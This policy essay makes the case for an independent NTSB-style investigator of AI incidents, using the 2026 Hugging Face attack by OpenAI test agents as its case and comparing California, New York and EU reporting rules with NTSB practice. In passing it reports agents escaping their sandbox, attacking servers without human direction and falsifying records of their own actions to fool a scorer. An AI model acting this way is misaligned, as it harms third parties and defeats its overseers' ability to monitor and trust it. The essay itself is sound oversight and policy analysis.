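A mandatory independent investigation could have found out why OpenAI's staff let their tests continue before the attack on Hugging Face. Neither the company's reports nor the researchers it invited have explained this. No law in California, New York or the European Union requires such an investigation. American transport has had an independent investigator for half a century, and several researchers and members of Congress want something similar for AI. The American government tried the idea in cybersecurity, where its review board lasted less than three years.

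### What present law requires

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", the law's term for broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the law's text as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the 72 hours begin as soon as a developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its conclusion.

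The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines that depend on the harm.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code |
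| Who must find the cause | Nobody | Nobody, though the regulator may ask for more information | The company, under the code |
| Who sees the report | State officials | State officials | EU and sometimes national officials |
| What the public gets | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | An anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No automatic publication |

A California report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The insurance publisher IRMI lists the same four items for New York. A company could comply in four sentences without mentioning a cause. New York's regulator could require companies to state a cause without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets it require further information after an incident.

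A shorter reporting deadline would have made no difference in July 2026, although commentators often compare the two states' deadlines. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its models to the attack, and it told the public the next day. Its first post also contained more information than either state's form would have required. The states' yearly summaries will contain even less, since neither state can name the company in them.

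### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency office said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of the following:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured.
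- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

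OpenAI lost control of its models, and they attacked another company without human direction. But nobody was injured, and no public account puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion. The law requires a company to report an AI agent that causes an injury such as a broken arm, but it may not require a report when an agent breaks into 41 servers.

Deception is the closest fit. The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. METR and Redwood Research later found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions, mostly to fool the automated scorer. Lawyers could dispute whether fooling a scorer subverts a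 developer's controls, and whether it made a catastrophe more likely.

The state may well have been right, but its official gave this answer 16 days before METR and Redwood published that finding. In a later statement to Mission Local, the emergency office said the law is not meant to capture all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is a reasonable limit for a law about catastrophes, but it means a company can have a very informative failure without having to explain it to the state.

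State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits, and these might have exposed weak monitoring at OpenAI before July. But auditors check whether a company follows its safety procedures rather than working out how a particular failure happened, as accident investigators do.

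### What notifying the EU achieved

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. But EU rules did not then require an independent investigation, or require OpenAI to share what it learned with other developers.

The EU goes further than either American state in one respect. Its code of practice asks a company for a root-cause analysis, including any safeguard failures that contributed to the incident, and for a final report within 60 days of resolving it. However, the company writes this analysis itself and can omit whatever it could omit from a public postmortem. Officials can question what they receive, but other developers may never read it.

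The European Commission can also demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model and impose fines. These powers took effect for general-purpose models on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's first post. They allow an outside inquiry but don't guarantee one, and evaluating a model may not explain why an employee ignored an alert about it.

### How the transport investigator works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began work in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. In 1974 Congress made it independent, because the department also contained the regulators whose mistakes an investigation might expose. The NTSB has about 400 staff and five board members, and no more than three of the board members can belong to the same political party. It can't fine an airline, ground an aircraft or change a regulation.

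Investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) depend on early notice. An airline must immediately report accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody was hurt. It must then preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and all related records until the NTSB takes or releases them. The NTSB can inspect premises and subpoena documents and witnesses, so it can investigate without the airline's consent.

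The NTSB can't employ an expert on every engine, so it makes the companies involved "parties" to the investigation. They send engineers, who work in groups under an NTSB investigator, but they can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them. The parties can suggest findings, but the NTSB writes the analysis and decides the probable cause. During the investigation, they may pass on information within their own organisations to prevent another accident, but they can't publish their own account of its findings.

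The NTSB enforced this rule after an AI incident in March 2018, when a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. Tesla published details while the investigation was under way and blamed the driver for not paying attention, saying the car had warned him to put his hands on the wheel. The NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. The NTSB later disclosed that the last of those warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash.

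Explanations that shift blame are often partly true, and the final report in 2020 confirmed part of Tesla's. The driver had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. But the investigators, who did not work for Tesla, also found causes that Tesla had left out. Autopilot had steered the car towards the barrier, Tesla's method of checking drivers' attention was ineffective, and the highway agency had not repaired a damaged crash cushion.

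Nobody can use the NTSB's final report, including its finding of probable cause, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Victims can still use the facts its investigators gathered, so they don't have to choose between a candid inquiry and a chance to sue. A company's lawyers might want more protection than this, because an email in which a manager rejects a safety measure would still be available to the victims.

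The NTSB addresses each recommendation to a named organisation and publishes whether the response was acceptable. It says organisations have adopted more than 80 percent of its recommendations, but it cannot compel them to do so. In 2017 it asked Tesla to monitor drivers better. Tesla did not recall about two million cars to strengthen its driver monitoring until December 2023, after an inquiry by the road safety regulator. An independent investigator may therefore need the support of a regulator that can compel changes.

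### The board that copied it for cybersecurity

President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work in February 2022. Its best-known inquiry examined how hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to take emails from senior American officials. In September 2023 Microsoft published a post saying the hackers had probably obtained the key from a file created when one of its systems crashed. Microsoft later found no evidence that the file had contained the key. It told the board in November that the post was inaccurate but did not correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

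In its report that April, the board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It could not establish how the hackers had got the key, and made clear that Microsoft couldn't either. This is one of the best examples of an outside inquiry reopening an explanation a company had presented as nearly settled. Microsoft responded by linking part of its executives' pay to security.

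But the board was much weaker than the NTSB. It could not subpoena anyone, so it relied on companies to cooperate. Its members had other jobs, some of them at security companies that competed with those under review. The deputy chair, a Google executive, stood aside from the Microsoft inquiry, which reduced the conflict of interest but also deprived the board of an expert. The board also never investigated the hacking campaign involving SolarWinds software, although Biden's order had made that its first task.

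The board also existed only by presidential order, inside the Department of Homeland Security. On 20 January 2025, the first day of Donald Trump's second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. The board never finished its investigation of Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. A law would protect such a board better, though not completely. Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chair in May 2025, but the agency continued its investigations.

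### Proposals for AI

Before the Hugging Face attack, CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposed an independent board to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents. The board would work alongside mandatory, voluntary and public reporting.

GovAI's seven recommendations would extend current law in several places. Companies would have to report near misses, as well as incidents that happen in training, testing or internal use. They would also have to preserve specified data, and there would be more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to its developer. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases. A pilot "safe harbour" would give companies some protection to encourage early, candid reports. Developers would have to plan repairs, someone would check that they carried them out, and the lessons would go to the whole industry.

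The near-miss rule could cover many more cases. According to KQED, the day before OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face attack, the company disclosed that it had paused a different model after that model left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. No death or billion-dollar loss followed, so such an event could easily fall outside the present rules.

METR's proposal focuses more on what the investigators would do. In late July 2026, METR published a list of questions about how an agent behaved and how its training had produced that behaviour. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the deepest inquiries, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see whether the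 behaviour changes. These tests would give much stronger evidence of a cause than what an agent wrote about its motives, but retraining a large model could be extremely expensive.

Most of the questions on METR's list, as The Decoder summarises it, are about models and training. An inquiry could answer them all and still not establish who restarted OpenAI's tests on 7 July. Investigators could ask if they were allowed to interview staff, as METR demands, but a law should explicitly include managers' decisions in the inquiry's scope. Otherwise a company could reasonably object that such questions are outside it.

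Members of Congress have several proposals of their own:

- A House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran would combine investigation with legal protection. PolicyRisk's *HR9477* explains that nobody could use material created only to prepare an incident report against the company in court. A federal department could issue subpoenas and impose fines of up to $2 million for each violation, for every day it continued.
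- The FRONTIER Act would create a senior official in the Commerce Department to receive incident reports and license outside auditors, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that it would also displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act.
- The SAFE AI Act would require incident reports and allow the government to stop dangerous models in an emergency. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a floor on which states could build. Its sponsors had published only an outline by 19 November.
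- A bipartisan bill would create a review board for cybersecurity and AI, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported on 18 November.

The review board is the closest of these to the NTSB in name. Its value would depend on whether it could compel evidence and whether its members worked for it full time. The bill was still a proposal when DiMolfetta reported on it, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

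Earlier AI bills have moved slowly. Eleven cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). There is some bipartisan interest, since seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans. But *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) also describes steadfast White House opposition to AI regulation.

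### The Hugging Face attack with an investigator

If an AI board with the NTSB's powers had existed in summer 2026, and companies had been required to report near misses during internal tests, OpenAI would probably have had to contact the board on 5 July. That day, responders found an unauthorised user with administrator-level control of an internal service.

That report might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later, before the board could have done much, and a board like the NTSB could not have ordered the company to wait. But a good form would have included questions about what the intruder had been trying to do and whether there had been earlier alerts. Somebody at OpenAI would have had to look up the alert of 27 June or write "unknown", and either answer would have made it harder to treat the software flaw as the whole explanation. A reporting rule can't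 help much unless the people applying it recognise a near miss, and the alert itself would probably not have produced a report, because the on-call staff had decided that the test did not need to stop.

On 16 July, Hugging Face would have told the board that an unknown AI agent had attacked its systems. Hugging Face's records contained the address of an OpenAI system, so the board could have traced that address and asked the large AI companies to check their own tests. OpenAI made the connection on its own on 20 July, so the board would have saved four days at most. It would help far more if the developer never noticed the connection or chose to stay silent.

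The board would then have ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence. OpenAI could still have switched off its prototype, but it would have had to keep a copy that investigators could run under secure conditions. It would also have had to keep the training records, the agents' messages, and the staff's tickets and chats. METR and Redwood needed three visits to get most of the relevant transcripts. A board could have demanded the full set at the start, along with server logs to compare with the records that some agents had falsified.

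If an independent investigation had been mandatory, OpenAI would have been a party to it, along with Hugging Face and perhaps the experts who had built the test. The investigating board could have announced that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI would not have been free to say in its first public post, one day into its own inquiry, that "all evidence" showed the models were "hyperfocused" on their test.

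Restricting what OpenAI can say could also delay other companies' responses. OpenAI's post prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic would probably have started later if the board had spent two weeks agreeing the wording of its announcement. An AI investigator should therefore publish urgent facts within a day or two, let companies warn others about a danger at any time, and restrict only their explanations of the cause.

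The interviews would have differed most. Investigators could have asked the on-call staff what they knew about the agents' message board on 27 June, and compared their answers with the ticket. They could have asked who approved the restart on 7 July, what that person had read, and whether anyone had worried about delaying a model. METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess this part of OpenAI's conduct.

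The answers might have helped OpenAI. For now, the company can only assert that its leaders lacked information, and few outsiders have reason to believe it. Confirmation from a board would be much more convincing.

The NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts about a month after an accident and a full report after one or two years. On that timetable, an AI board would have published its first facts around the same time as OpenAI's report of 26 August, and it might still be working on the causes in 2027. Its account of the agents' behaviour would probably resemble METR and Redwood's, since it would use many of the same transcripts. But it could also rerun the prototype with solvable tasks to find out how much the impossible ones contributed.

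Finally, the board would check the fixes. Six months later, it could ask how often staff had paused a test under OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts, and how many alerts they had classed as too minor for the rule. It could then publish whether it found the answers acceptable.

### Objections

An investigation that takes a year may describe a model nobody uses any more. AI companies release new models every few months, and the training that caused a failure may have changed several times before the report appears. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, but that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. Publishing findings in stages would solve much of the problem. Some causes also outlast the model, such as an unclear rule about who can stop a test.

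A board would also struggle to hire. AI companies pay far more than the government, and few people understand both how to train a frontier model and how to investigate an accident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about a proposal for a government agency to test models before release. If the agency misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway, so the requirement works only if the agency has enough staff to finish on time.

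The NTSB borrows engineers from the companies involved, and AI could reduce how much investigators have to read, as it did for METR and Redwood. A small board could fully investigate perhaps five cases a year and collect short reports on the rest, but it would need a clear rule for choosing the five. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

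Borrowing a company's engineers makes it easier for the company to influence the result. They understand its systems best, and they might steer an investigator towards a convenient explanation. Investigators may also hope for a job at a company they investigate. The board could limit this influence by having its own staff write the analysis, having engineers from a rival company or a university check it, and making investigators wait before joining a company they had investigated. These measures are imperfect, but they would give companies less control than OpenAI had over the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, where it chose the outside investigators and could redact what they wrote.

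Companies have better reason to worry about secrets leaking. A report that explained exactly how a model was trained would help competitors, and one that described an unrepaired flaw would help criminals. A copy of the model at a government office would attract spies, but investigators could avoid this by working on the company's premises.

Aviation has dealt with a similar conflict over cockpit recordings. The law forbids the NTSB from publishing the audio but lets it publish the relevant parts of a transcript. An AI board could similarly keep training methods confidential while publishing who received an alert and what they did about it. The important change would be that the board, not the company, decided what to remove.

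The Hugging Face attack has already prompted other inquiries. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement, eight states have sued OpenAI, and Mission Local reports that California's attorney general is investigating. Another inquiry could interfere with these, and employees who feared prosecution might refuse to answer investigators' questions. The NTSB normally leads investigations of transport accidents, but the FBI takes over if the cause appears to be an intentional crime. That test would need some thought for AI, because an agent may do something that would be criminal for a person without anyone having intended it.

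Criminal inquiries are still a poor substitute for a safety investigation. A prosecutor has to prove that somebody broke the law, and may have no interest in a lawful but foolish decision to restart a test. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for key records, but with little success, according to Mission Local. One body with the power to collect the facts might save the others some work, as long as it did not give prosecutors the statements staff made to help prevent another accident.

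Organisations may also learn more when they act voluntarily. In Haunschild and Rhee's study of car recalls, companies that had recalled cars by choice had fewer forced recalls later. An AI company compelled to take part in an investigation might likewise answer the investigators' questions and do nothing more. But a board like the NTSB would only recommend repairs, so the company would still decide whether and how to make them. It could also write its own postmortem for its engineers.

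Voluntary arrangements also depend on companies choosing to use them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others had already agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, though it was unclear how they used the agreement. Despite the agreement, Anthropic's search of July 2026 was evidently still necessary.

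A more serious worry is that mandatory investigation could discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents only by searching its old records. If each discovery had brought subpoenas and months of interviews, its managers might have preferred a smaller search. California's law creates a mild version of this problem, because its 15-day deadline starts only when the company discovers an incident.

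A board could reduce the temptation by treating companies that find and report their own incidents more leniently than those whose incidents come to light through a victim. GovAI's safe harbour could serve this purpose. The law could also require regular searches of test records, so that a company could not avoid an investigation by not looking. Investigators would have to check how thorough those searches were, since Anthropic's first search missed an incident.
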